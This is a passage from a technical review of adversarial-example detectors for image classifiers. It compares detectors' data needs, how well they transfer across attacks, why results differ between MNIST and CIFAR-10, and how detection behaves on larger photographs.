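Detectors need the most labelled images when they learn the whole detection rule from them. Grosse and colleagues, whose batch test could not judge single images, added an "adversarial" class to the classifier's outputs, so a digit classifier has eleven classes instead of ten. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it using its own training images, and trained a new classifier on two clean images for every adversarial one.

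When attacked directly, the new MNIST classifier flagged more than 99.7% of FGSM images at ε = 0.2 and above, and 84% of JSMA images. It also flagged about 0.5% of clean digits, and its accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to label images clean or adversarial. They trained it on the classifier's training set plus an adversarial copy of every image. Against FGSM, it was at least 99% accurate on both clean and adversarial images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

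Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both designs and trained them on CW images made from the entire MNIST training set. On new CW images made from the test set, the extra-class design detected 98.5% and the separate network detected 98%. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of CW images meant also flagging 40% of clean ones, which is 65% accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

Carlini and Wagner say that neither design claimed to work on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues reported near-perfect results there. The results probably differ because the attacks did. Gong and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests with varying ε used a detector trained at ε = 0.03. A perturbation of that size can move an image about ten times as far, by L2 distance, as CW needed on average. A full adversarial copy of the training set was enough for a detector to learn to detect the larger perturbations but not the smaller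 ones, so the shortage of labelled images can't be the whole problem.

### Why the need grows with the number of features

A detector that learns from raw pixels has to work out which of thousands of values matter. One that starts from a few well-chosen scores has much less to learn. The covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis detector shows how fast the burden grows. For d features, the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries:

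| Features | Distinct entries in the covariance matrix |
|---|---|
| 10 class probabilities | 55 |
| 512 features from a hidden layer | 131,328 |
| 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image | 4,720,128 |

The distance formula also uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which exists only if the images vary in every direction. A set of n images varies in at most n − 1 directions around its mean. With 300 adversarial images and 512 features, at least 213 directions show no variation, so the matrix has no inverse. A defender would need more than 512 adversarial images to describe them by their own mean and covariance, and many more for reliable estimates.

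Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector avoids this because its means and covariance are estimated from the classifier's clean training images. Adversarial images only help set the weight given to each layer's score in a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum of the scores into a probability. For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues fitted this regression on about 1,000 clean images and their adversarial versions.

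The LID detector divides the work in the same way. Ma and colleagues took one LID value from each of 26 stages of their CIFAR-10 network, so the logistic regression had 27 parameters, including a constant. They trained it on about 6,800 images, which were 80% of the test images that the network had labelled correctly, plus an adversarial and a noisy copy of each.

Neither figure is a minimum. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have about ten examples of the rarer class per weight, which would be 270 adversarial images for LID. A defender can choose the threshold without any adversarial images, by setting it at the score that 5% of clean images exceed. The defender then knows the false alarm rate, but still needs adversarial images to measure the detection rate.

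### When the attack changes

Gong and colleagues found that their detector could fail when only the size of the perturbation changed. After training on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 0.03, it caught 99.97% of adversarial images at that size and all of them at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at ε = 0.01. They report similar results on MNIST and SVHN, and say the detection rate was always close to 100% or zero. A defender should therefore train on small perturbations as well as large ones.

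Changing the attack method can be just as damaging. Gong and colleagues found that their detector did poorly on JSMA images after training on FGSM images, and vice versa. Training on both restored its accuracy to over 99% on each. They compare the two sets of adversarial images to separate datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because a network can learn both but has to be trained on each.

Grosse and colleagues found that detection transferred from JSMA to FGSM, but not the other way. After training on JSMA, their extra class caught 77% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1 and 97% at ε = 0.275. After training on FGSM, it caught only 9.6% of JSMA images, and the other 90% fooled the classifier. They suggest that JSMA images lie between the clean classes, while FGSM images lie off to one side. If so, a fairly crude boundary could separate FGSM images from clean ones but would be of little use against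 JSMA.

Detectors with only a few weights to learn often transfer better. Ma and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on other attacks. The table compares their AUCs with those of detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

| Attack in the test | Dropout uncertainty, trained on the same attack | Dropout uncertainty, trained on FGSM | LID, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on FGSM |
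|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM-A | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| BIM-B | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| JSMA | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| CW | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

The 0.027 is 1 − 0.973 because the detector's ranking was reversed. It had learned from FGSM images to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but BIM-B images have unusually low uncertainty.

LID did much better, though the test may slightly overstate how well it works. Ma and colleagues chose the number of neighbours, k, by its average performance across all five attacks, including those that were meant to be unknown to the detector. LID isn't very sensitive to k, so the effect is probably small.

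Transfer also depends on the classifier. On a ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector sometimes did much worse against DeepFool after training on FGSM alone. When Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on a DenseNet, training on FGSM alone lowered the detector's AUC by no more than 0.02 on any of three datasets. LID was less stable on the DenseNet, where its AUC against BIM on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.982 to 0.686.

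Badly chosen examples can lead to poor weights even if the features are good. Lee and colleagues also tested their detector on images that weren't adversarial, using it to flag photographed house numbers shown to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 91.9% of them with weights learned from real house numbers, but only 41.9% with weights learned from FGSM images.

### Detectors fitted on clean images alone

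A defender can avoid dependence on known attacks by describing only clean images and flagging whatever doesn't fit. Zheng and Hong (2018), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties*, describe a detector of this kind, which they call I-defender. It models the outputs of the classifier's fully connected hidden layers, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. For each class c, it fits a mixture of K Gaussian clouds to the outputs H(x) for clean training images:

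p(H(x) | c) = Σ wₖ · N(H(x); μ_ck, Σ_ck)

N is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ_ck and covariance Σ_ck, and wₖ is the weight of cloud k. If the classifier labels a new image "ship", the detector computes the image's density under the model for ships and flags the image if that density is below the threshold for that class. The thresholds also come from clean images, and one setting keeps 95% of the clean training images.

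On CIFAR-10, Zheng and Hong compared I-defender with a detection subnetwork by Metzen and colleagues, which learns from labelled adversarial images. Its training images came from an iterative attack with an L∞ limit. The second column shows how often the classifier still gave the right label, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

| Attack in the test | Classifier still right | Subnetwork | I-defender |
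|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, L∞ limit (as in training) | 13% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Iterative, L2 limit | 11% | 98.7% | 79.4% |
| Iterative, L∞ limit, weaker | 30% | 49.3% | 78.7% |
| FGSM | 28% | 69.0% | 87.5% |
| FGSM, weaker | 46% | 49.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepFool | 25% | 49.3% | 87.6% |

The subnetwork was excellent at detecting the attack it was trained on and a closely related one, but it did no better than chance against DeepFool or even a weaker version of its training attack. I-defender was not trained on any attack, and its results varied much less.

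The table's caption labels these figures AUCs, but they are almost certainly accuracies, because I-defender's figures change with its threshold and an AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. If I-defender flagged 5% of clean test images, an accuracy of 81.3% would mean that it caught about 68% of the attacks, and across the table it would have caught between 62% and 80%. Ignoring known attacks makes I-defender less accurate. The subnetwork can learn what a particular attack does to the features, while I-defender has to judge every kind of deviation by how rare it is among clean images. Like the Mahalanobis detector, it can also flag clean images that are unusual.

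I-defender did better on simpler pictures. Against FGSM images made on a different network, its AUC on MNIST rose from 0.964 at ε = 0.1 to 0.993 at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST, which replaces the digits with clothing, it rose from 0.930 to 0.985. In an ImageNet test, its AUC was 0.972 against an iterative attack, but most of the attack images hadn't fooled the classifier. They were made on a separately trained copy of it, and the original still labelled 63% of them correctly, compared with 71% of clean photographs.

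### Getting by with 400 clean images

I-defender replaces adversarial images with clean ones, and it uses the classifier's whole training set. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, needed far fewer. Their method works as follows:

1. For each class, average the features of the clean images from the layer before the output. The result is the class's prototype.
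2. Draw a random matrix that compresses the 512 features to 16, and apply it to the new image and to all the prototypes.
3. Record which prototype is nearest to the image after compression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other random matrices, eight in all.
5. Find the label that came up most often and compute its share of the eight results. Flag the image if the share is below a threshold.

The method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random compression roughly preserves distances with high probability. A clean image of a ship that lies much closer to the ship prototype than to any other should stay closest to it in nearly every compressed version. An adversarial image may have some features that resemble a ship and others that resemble a truck. Each random matrix mixes these features differently, so the nearest prototype varies between compressed versions. If it is the ship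 in five versions and the truck in three, the ship's share is 5/8 = 0.625.

Prototypes need little data because they are plain averages. Drenkow and colleagues computed them from 400 clean images, or 40 per class on CIFAR-10. With these prototypes, their detector reached AUCs between 0.92 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, across three classifiers and six ways of altering the images. Increasing the number of matrices from two to 32 raised the AUC against FGSM from 0.768 to 0.974 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

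They also refitted LID and Mahalanobis distance without adversarial images, replacing the logistic regression with a method that learns only from clean data. With the same 400 images and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, both had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.61. The arithmetic above suggests that Mahalanobis distance did poorly because 400 images are too few for an invertible covariance matrix of 512 features. With ten times as many clean images, its AUC against the four attacks tested rose to between 0.83 and 0.90. LID did not improve with the extra images, and its AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.59.

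The random-subspace method's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0.86 and 0.89 for PGD, JSMA and CW, and to about 0.52 for FGSM, when the attacker chose the wrong label in advance. On mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, its AUC was only 0.74 to 0.79 against the same kinds of attack without a chosen label, even with 2,000 clean images and 32 matrices. The tests also left out clean images that the classifier got wrong. Such images often lie between classes, where the nearest prototype is likely to change, so the false alarm rate in practice could be higher than these results suggest.

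### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors still differ widely in how much labelled data they use. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which represents the classifier's processing of each image as a graph, trains on 800 clean and 800 adversarial CIFAR-10 images per attack. That is fewer than a full copy of the training set but more than the Gaussian process detector used. *NeuroTrace* also separates two tests that many evaluations confuse. Training a detector on a mixture of attacks and testing it on each one shows whether it can handle several attacks, but not whether it can handle a new one. To test it on new attacks, *NeuroTrace* trains on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tests on attacks that don't, then does the reverse. *FeatureLens* (2025) also uses different attacks for training and testing.

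*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports some of the best transfer results. Its detector was trained on images from a fast-gradient attack and PGD, then tested on four other attacks. It detected 100% of CW images and between 98% and 100% of images from the other three. The study reports precision, the share of alarms that are correct, instead of a false alarm rate. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the precision figures of 89% to 95% imply false alarm rates of about 5% to 12%. Nearly all the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be if each test had 200 images. If half of those were adversarial, a measured detection rate of 95% would be uncertain by about plus or minus four points, so small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better.

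Other detectors are meant to work without adversarial training images. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) reports high accuracy across several attacks with no attack-specific training. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and combines similarity scores into a single decision. Because those features don't come from the classifier under attack, the detector may not need to be rebuilt when that classifier is replaced.

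Most feature-based detectors need new labelled adversarial images when the classifier changes, since a new classifier computes different features. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* kept detection rates of 93% to 97% when the test images came from attacks on a different network, but one of the methods it was compared with caught only 17% of CW images in that test, down from 51%. *GraphRectify* (2026) adapts a detector trained for one network to another, so a defender who often updates the classifier may not have to make a new labelled set each time.

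## Why is MNIST easier than CIFAR-10?

Most of the detectors described so far did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. But attacks also usually change a digit far more than they change a photograph, so the images themselves may not be the only reason for the gap. The clearest example of a detector that does benefit from the images depends on how MNIST's makers framed the digits.

### A detector built on principal components

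*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a detector that uses only pixel values. It applies principal component analysis, which Li and Li used on a network's features, to the clean training images. The analysis ranks directions called components. In photographs, the first components are broad patterns, such as a light top and a dark bottom, and the last are fine speckle. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so clean photographs contain little speckle. In Tiny ImageNet, the first 5,000 of 12,288 components hold 99.92% of the variance. Attacks like FGSM change pixels without keeping neighbouring values similar, so they add speckle.

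The detector works as follows:

1. Subtract the average training image x̄ from the new image x.
2. For each component uⱼ, measure how far the result extends along it, and divide by the standard deviation of the training images along that component: zⱼ = uⱼ · (x − x̄) / √λⱼ
3. Compute the variance of the last few z values and flag the image if it is high.

The division in step 2, known as whitening, puts all components on the same scale, so a small change along a component where clean images hardly vary produces a large z.

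Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector on FGSM with a step of 10/255 and on an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. They kept only images for which the network assigned a probability above 50% to a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Dataset | Components used | AUC, FGSM | AUC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | last 84 of 784 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | last 572 of 3,072 | 1.000 | 0.928 |
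| Tiny ImageNet | last 2,288 of 12,288 | 1.000 | 0.924 |

### The empty border

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack. On MNIST, the adversarial digits again differed sharply from clean ones in the last components, and the detector caught them. The last 74 components held less than 10⁻³⁰ of the training set's variance, so little that Carlini and Wagner looked for a cause.

Carlini and Wagner found the reason at the edges of the images. MNIST's makers placed each digit in the middle of a larger frame, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist almost entirely of these border pixels. Ordinary attacks change them along with the rest of the image, which triggers the detector. Carlini and Wagner give the size of the digits as 24 × 24 pixels, but MNIST's makers scaled them to 20 × 20, according to *Cold Case* (2019), which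 reconstructs how the dataset was built. A 20 × 20 digit leaves 384 of the 784 pixels blank. Its position in the frame varies a little, so only the outermost pixels are blank in nearly every image.

A toy image with two pixels shows how this can accidentally make a perfect detector. Suppose the first pixel varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the second is zero in every clean image. An attack adds 0.01 to both. For the first pixel, z changes by 0.01/0.3 = 0.03, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. For the second, the formula divides by zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel's code, in a notebook called *adversarial whitening*, avoids this by adding 10⁻¹¹ to each λⱼ, so z rises from 0 to 0.01/√10⁻¹¹ = 3,162. Any threshold between those two values detects every attack of this kind with no false alarms.

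This detector uses no information about how attacks fool classifiers. It would flag a speck of dust on the second pixel and miss an attack that changed only the first. If the second pixel had a standard deviation of 0.1 in clean images, as it might in a photograph, the attack would change its z by only 0.1 and the detector would miss it.

Hendrycks and Gimpel report that every FGSM digit scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. A number that large comes from dividing by a value close to zero. With 10⁻¹¹ added to λⱼ, raising a single border pixel of an 8-bit image by one grey level increases the score by roughly 18,000.

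### Two different results on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, and concluded that the detector is specific to MNIST. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported AUCs above 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs don't have the blank border of MNIST images.

The size of the perturbations can probably explain both results. In the notebook, clean CIFAR-10 images have an average score of 1.46, with a standard deviation of 2.05, and FGSM images average 72.2. FGSM with a step of 10/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to 2.17. If a smaller perturbation is spread over the components in the same way, the rise in the score shrinks with the square of its size:

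| Attack on CIFAR-10 | L2 distance | Estimated rise in score | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 10/255 | 2.17 | 70.8 (measured) | 35 |
| Iterative, steps of 1/255 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| CW | 0.169 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The distance for the iterative attack comes from another of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments with the same step size, and the distance for CW is Carlini and Wagner's average. The estimates are rough, but they fit a perfect AUC for FGSM, a good one for the iterative attack and no visible difference for CW. The detector therefore measures a real property of photographs, their lack of speckle, but it needs a fairly large perturbation. On MNIST, the blank border lets it detect almost any change.

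### Ink and photographs

MNIST digits are unusual inside the border too. They began as black-and-white images, and *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the dataset's own web page, explains that the greys come from smoothing when the images were resized. Most pixels are therefore close to 0 or 1, and a faint grey haze over the background is unlike anything in the clean data. Even counting the pixels that are exactly zero would reveal many attacks. Photographs like those in CIFAR-10 contain every shade, so a slightly lighter pixel doesn't stand out.

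In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters for a related defence. The defence tries to erase the perturbation by rounding every pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the classifier. In the median MNIST digit, an attacker could push only 47 of the 784 pixels from one level to the other. CIFAR-10's colours did not form separate clusters that rounding could use.

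Chen and colleagues then rounded to just two levels and tested networks that had been trained on the original images. The first two columns of numbers show accuracy on clean images, and the other two show accuracy against an attacker who knew about the rounding.

| Dataset | Clean, original | Clean, two levels | Attacked, original | Attacked, two levels | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 75.4% | 0.3 |
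| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2% | 77.2% | 0% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 38.3% | 4.2% | 18.1% | 2/255 |

Attack settings can't explain the results on clean images, which involve no attack. Unlike CIFAR-10 pictures, digits keep nearly all the information the classifier needs when reduced to black and white. Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing with more shades of grey, falls in between, so using small greyscale images isn't enough to make the defence work well. Under attack, rounding helped most on MNIST, even though ε was 38 times as large there as on CIFAR-10.

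This defence doesn't detect adversarial images, so the figures are only indirect evidence about detectors. But a detector that works on pixels has the same problem, because it also needs clean values to differ clearly from altered ones.

### How large are the perturbations?

The other large difference between the datasets is the size of the attacks. Lee and colleagues, who built the Gaussian process detector, report the average L2 distance for five attacks on each dataset. Dividing this distance by the square root of the number of values in an image (28 for MNIST and 55.4 for CIFAR-10) gives the root mean square change per value, which can be compared across the two datasets.

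| Attack | L2, MNIST | Per value | L2, CIFAR-10 | Per value | Ratio per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.47 | 0.231 | 1.94 | 0.035 | 6.6 |
| BIM | 5.66 | 0.202 | 0.97 | 0.018 | 12 |
| JSMA | 5.11 | 0.183 | 3.88 | 0.070 | 2.6 |
| DeepFool | 1.86 | 0.066 | 0.11 | 0.0020 | 33 |
| CW | 1.43 | 0.051 | 0.08 | 0.0014 | 35 |

The experimenters chose the perturbation size for FGSM and BIM, setting ε to 0.4 on MNIST and 9/255 on CIFAR-10. That is 102 grey levels against 9, a ratio of about 11. The ratio in the table is smaller for FGSM because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1, so darkening a black pixel has no effect. If all 784 MNIST pixels had moved by 0.4, the L2 distance would have been 11.2. The measured distance of 6.47 corresponds to about 262 pixels moving by that amount, a third of the total. On CIFAR-10, the measured 1.94 is almost exactly what FGSM produces when every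 value moves by 9/255.

Nobody chose the size of the DeepFool and CW perturbations, because both attacks stop at the decision boundary. Both nearly always succeeded, and their perturbations are over 30 times as large per value on MNIST because the boundary is much further from a typical digit than from a typical CIFAR-10 picture. This difference in distance comes from the images and the networks trained on them, but we can't tell from the experiments how much each contributes.

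Tiny perturbations aren't a problem for every detector. The Gaussian process detector, which doesn't take pixels as input, detected CW images almost equally well on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### What rounding to 8 bits would do

An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 0.0039 apart on the 0-to-1 scale. The average CW change on CIFAR-10, 0.0014 per value, is only 0.37 of a level. If every value moved by exactly that much, saving the image would round them all back to their original values.

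Real perturbations change some values more than others. *David and Goliath* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences on networks for small devices, includes DeepFool perturbations on CIFAR-10 with the same L2 distance of 0.08. They changed nearly all of the 3,072 values, by an average of 0.27 levels, and the largest change was typically two or three levels. If the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.37 levels, rounding erases about five out of six of them and rounds the rest to whole levels. The perturbation's total size hardly changes, but only a crude version of the attacker's pattern remains, and it may no longer fool the classifier.

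Experiments on other datasets suggest that rounding can severely reduce an attack's success rate. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran published attack tools with default settings and rounded the results to whole levels. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the success rate fell from 100% to 10% for the L2 version of CW and from 100% to 23% for DeepFool. BIM's success rate did not fall, because its steps are already whole levels. On MNIST, the success rate of FGSM with ε = 0.3 fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%. Bu, Duan and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10. *David and Goliath* did, but with a much stronger filter that reduced the number of colour levels and smoothed the image. This filter restored one network's accuracy on the DeepFool images to 81.3%.

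Careful attackers can avoid the problem. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the CW attack, describes a search that repairs a rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time. The search never failed in the paper's experiments, and all the reported success rates account for rounding.

Lee and colleagues don't mention rounding pixel values to whole levels. If they left it out, some of their CW and DeepFool images from CIFAR-10 couldn't exist as ordinary files, and others would be classified correctly again once saved. An attacker who sends files may need somewhat larger perturbations, which would be easier for a pixel-based detector to catch. Tests with unrounded images may therefore make CIFAR-10 look harder than it is in practice. This problem hardly arises on MNIST, where the average CW change is 13 levels.

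### One detector at equal ε

Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, tested one detector on both datasets with the same values of ε. It treats an image as a matrix of numbers and splits it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern has a strength, its singular value s. In most images a few patterns are strong and the rest are weak. A perturbation can change any singular value by only a limited amount, but that amount may be large compared with the weak ones. The detector adds up their squares:

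ρ = sₘ² + sₘ₊₁² + … + s_P²

P is the number of singular values. The sum starts at the first position m where, in 95% of clean training images, the singular value is at most 1% of the largest one. The detector flags any image whose ρ is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile for clean images, so its false alarm rate is about 10%. The detector needs no adversarial images. The table gives the detection rates for FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack, a variant of BIM that carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

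| ε | MNIST, all three attacks | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 81% | 79% | 78% |

An MNIST digit fills at most 20 of the 28 rows, so the blank border includes at least eight rows of zeros, and at least eight of the image's 28 singular values are exactly zero. The lower limit for ρ is 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ on MNIST, which is zero apart from rounding error, and about 4 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10.

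But a perturbation should raise ρ, so the upper limit matters more, and the two datasets' upper limits are closer, at 0.0027 for MNIST and 0.008 for CIFAR-10. At equal ε, a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image also has about four times the total squared size of one on MNIST, because the image has about four times as many values. These limits don't obviously explain why the detector does worse on CIFAR-10. Detection on CIFAR-10 also gets worse as ε grows, which is strange because larger perturbations should be easier to detect. Kumar doesn't explain this.

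The two datasets also weren't tested under equal conditions. The classifiers differed, and Kumar measured ε after preprocessing, which can rescale the pixels differently for each network, so the same ε may mean different changes to the original images. An ε of 0.01 is also probably too small to fool an MNIST classifier often, so many of the digits in the 100% result may not have been adversarial.

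The detector missed FGSM images with ε = 0.0001, and Kumar reports no results for ε between 0.0001 and 0.01. The CW perturbations that Lee and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 were 0.0014 per value, which falls in this gap if preprocessing leaves the scale unchanged. Kumar used PGD instead of CW.

### Separating the images from the attacks

It isn't obvious whether a fair comparison of MNIST and CIFAR-10 should hold perturbation size or attack success rate constant. At the same small ε, most attacks on MNIST fail, and attacks that succeed as often as those on CIFAR-10 need much larger perturbations.

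Carlini and Wagner's CW perturbations were about 24 times as large per value on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, so either the images or the size of the changes could explain why kernel density worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. In Lee and colleagues' results for FGSM and BIM, the chosen ε also differed between the datasets, and their CIFAR-10 network was much deeper than their MNIST one.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's FGSM test comes closest to holding perturbation size constant. It used a step of 10/255 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the AUC was perfect on both. The gap between the datasets appeared only with the iterative attack, which can take as many steps as needed. Even the FGSM comparison is imperfect, because they discarded failed attacks. A step of 10/255 probably fools few MNIST networks, so the remaining digits may have been unusually easy to attack.

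Changing the pictures while keeping the attack the same would separate the causes better. Researchers could put a black frame around every CIFAR-10 picture, retrain the classifier and let the attack change the frame too. If the blank border is what makes the principal component detector so sensitive, the detector should then catch even CW images almost perfectly. Researchers could also paste MNIST digits onto photographs, which should remove most of the detector's advantage on MNIST. None of these studies tried either experiment.

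## Do statistical detectors fail on larger photographs?

Sutanto and Lee claim in *Real-Time Adversarial Attack Detection with Deep Image Prior* that most statistical detectors work only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. One reason they give is that extracting the statistics takes many adversarial examples, and another is that it is hard to find a feature that describes the adversarial region well. They credit the Gaussian process detector with needing fewer examples and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) with describing the region better, but argue that such detectors still work only where adversarial and clean images are fairly easy to tell apart. They also say that the noise is weaker on real photographs than on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

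That last reason is more about the attacks than the pictures. If weak noise causes the failures, a detector that fails on photographs should also fail on small pictures when the noise is equally weak.

### The experiment behind the claim

Sutanto and Lee tested their own detector and several older ones on 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, half of them with adversarial noise. For photographs, they used 1,000 pictures of dogs and cats at 224 × 224 pixels, again half of them with adversarial noise, and pictures from one randomly chosen ImageNet class. The table gives the accuracies they report for their detector and three statistical ones. A range covers several values of ε, and the two figures for CW are for κ = 0 and κ = 10.

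| Dataset | Attack | Density and dropout | Gaussian process | LID | Sutanto and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.1 to 0.4 | 78–91% | 80–94% | 78–92% | 51–86% |
| | BIM, ε = 0.1 to 0.4 | 94–98% | 70–83% | 81–98% | 49–79% |
| | CW | "n/w" | 91%, 97% | 67%, 64% | 71%, 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 1/255 to 9/255 | 55–60% | 58–65% | 67–71% | 76–80% |
| | BIM, ε = 1/255 to 9/255 | 58–66% | 55–83% | 78–87% | 79–80% |
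| | CW | "n/w" | 88%, 95% | 88%, 82% | 79%, 87% |
| Dogs and cats | all three | "n/w" | "n/w" | "n/w" | 85–96% |
| ImageNet | all three | "n/w" | "n/w" | "n/w" | 80–97% |

Sutanto and Lee write that the density-and-dropout detector and the Gaussian process detector were much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. This was true of both against FGSM, but the smallest ε on MNIST was nearly three times the largest on CIFAR-10, so weaker attacks may explain part of the drop. Against CW, the Gaussian process detector lost only two or three percentage points, and LID did much better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

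The Gaussian process results are also evidence against part of the earlier explanation of how that detector works. If it relied only on closeness to the decision boundary, it should have missed CW images with κ = 10, which lie further into the wrong class, but it caught them more often than those with κ = 0. It also reached 83% against BIM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 9/255, where Lee and colleagues had measured 50%. These results may be due to the classifier. Sutanto and Lee used a simple five-layer network, which probably had low confidence on many clean pictures, so a very confident prediction would have been unusual, and the detector could learn that from labelled examples.

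There are no figures for the three statistical detectors on photographs. Sutanto and Lee write that these detectors "did not work with the real-life images" and could not be evaluated. They report "n/w" instead of an accuracy, which could mean that the detectors were only guessing (an accuracy of 50%), that the training failed, or that the software didn't run. Nothing in the methods rules out photographs. The Gaussian process detector, for example, uses only the class probabilities, which for dogs and cats means two numbers per picture. Sutanto and Lee also report "n/w" for density and dropout against CW on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Feinman and colleagues had got good results against the L0 version of the attack.

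The explanation that noise is weaker on photographs is only partly correct for this experiment. The tests on photographs used ε values of 1 to 6 for FGSM and 10 and 20 for BIM, presumably out of 255. This noise is weaker than that used on MNIST, but compared with CIFAR-10 it is similar for FGSM and stronger for BIM.

Sutanto and Lee were also proposing a rival detector. It starts with a network trained on clean images to blur a picture without changing the classifier's response. The detector adjusts this network to reproduce the picture under test, but stops after a few steps because the picture's own detail returns before any adversarial noise does. It then compares the classifier's responses to the reconstruction and the original. A large difference suggests an attack.

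They tuned the number of steps and the alarm threshold by hand to maximize accuracy, choosing ten steps and a threshold of 98 for the small datasets, and two steps and a threshold of 74 for the photographs. They don't mention keeping separate images for this tuning, so the accuracies may be too high, and they don't say whether they tuned the older detectors similarly. Their detector fell to chance on MNIST at large ε because it quickly reproduced the strong black-and-white noise along with the digit. The experiment shows that their method can work on photographs, but it is very weak evidence that statistical detectors can't.

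### What a larger picture changes

A larger picture could make detection easier because it provides more values from which to estimate the noise. Suppose the natural noise in a picture, such as camera grain, has a standard deviation of 0.03, and an attack adds an unrelated perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.008. Their variances add, so the noise variance rises by 7%, from 0.0009 to 0.000964. An estimate of the variance from n independent values has a typical relative error of √(2/n), which is 2.6% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.36% for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph. The 7% rise is therefore 2.8 standard errors in the small picture and 19.5 in the large one.

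But this assumes that the detector knows how noisy the picture was before the attack. Noise varies between pictures, and one taken at dusk has much more of it than one taken at noon. If the natural noise variance typically differs by 50% from one picture to the next, a rise of 7% is only 0.14 of that spread. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the AUC is 0.54, barely better than chance. Extra pixels don't help, because they only make the measurement of the picture's current noise more exact, and the detector still doesn't know how much noise there was before the attack.

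A detector can avoid this problem by measuring something that varies less between clean pictures. Suppose the ratio between fine noise and slightly coarser noise varies by only 2%, and the attack raises the fine noise by 7%, which is 3.5 times the natural spread. A large photograph has enough values for the detector to measure this ratio precisely, but a CIFAR-10 image doesn't.

Size can also help the attacker. The calculation so far keeps the change per value constant, as an attack with a fixed ε roughly does. DeepFool and CW look for the smallest L2 distance that fools the classifier. If that distance stays the same while the picture grows, the change per value shrinks:

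| | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| Same change per value | 2.8 standard errors | 19.5 standard errors |
| Same L2 distance | 2.8 standard errors | 0.4 standard errors |

A larger picture has 49 times as many values, so the signal becomes seven times as strong in the first case and one-seventh as strong in the second. Detection may therefore be harder on photographs than on small pictures for some attacks but not for others.

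### Natural scene statistics

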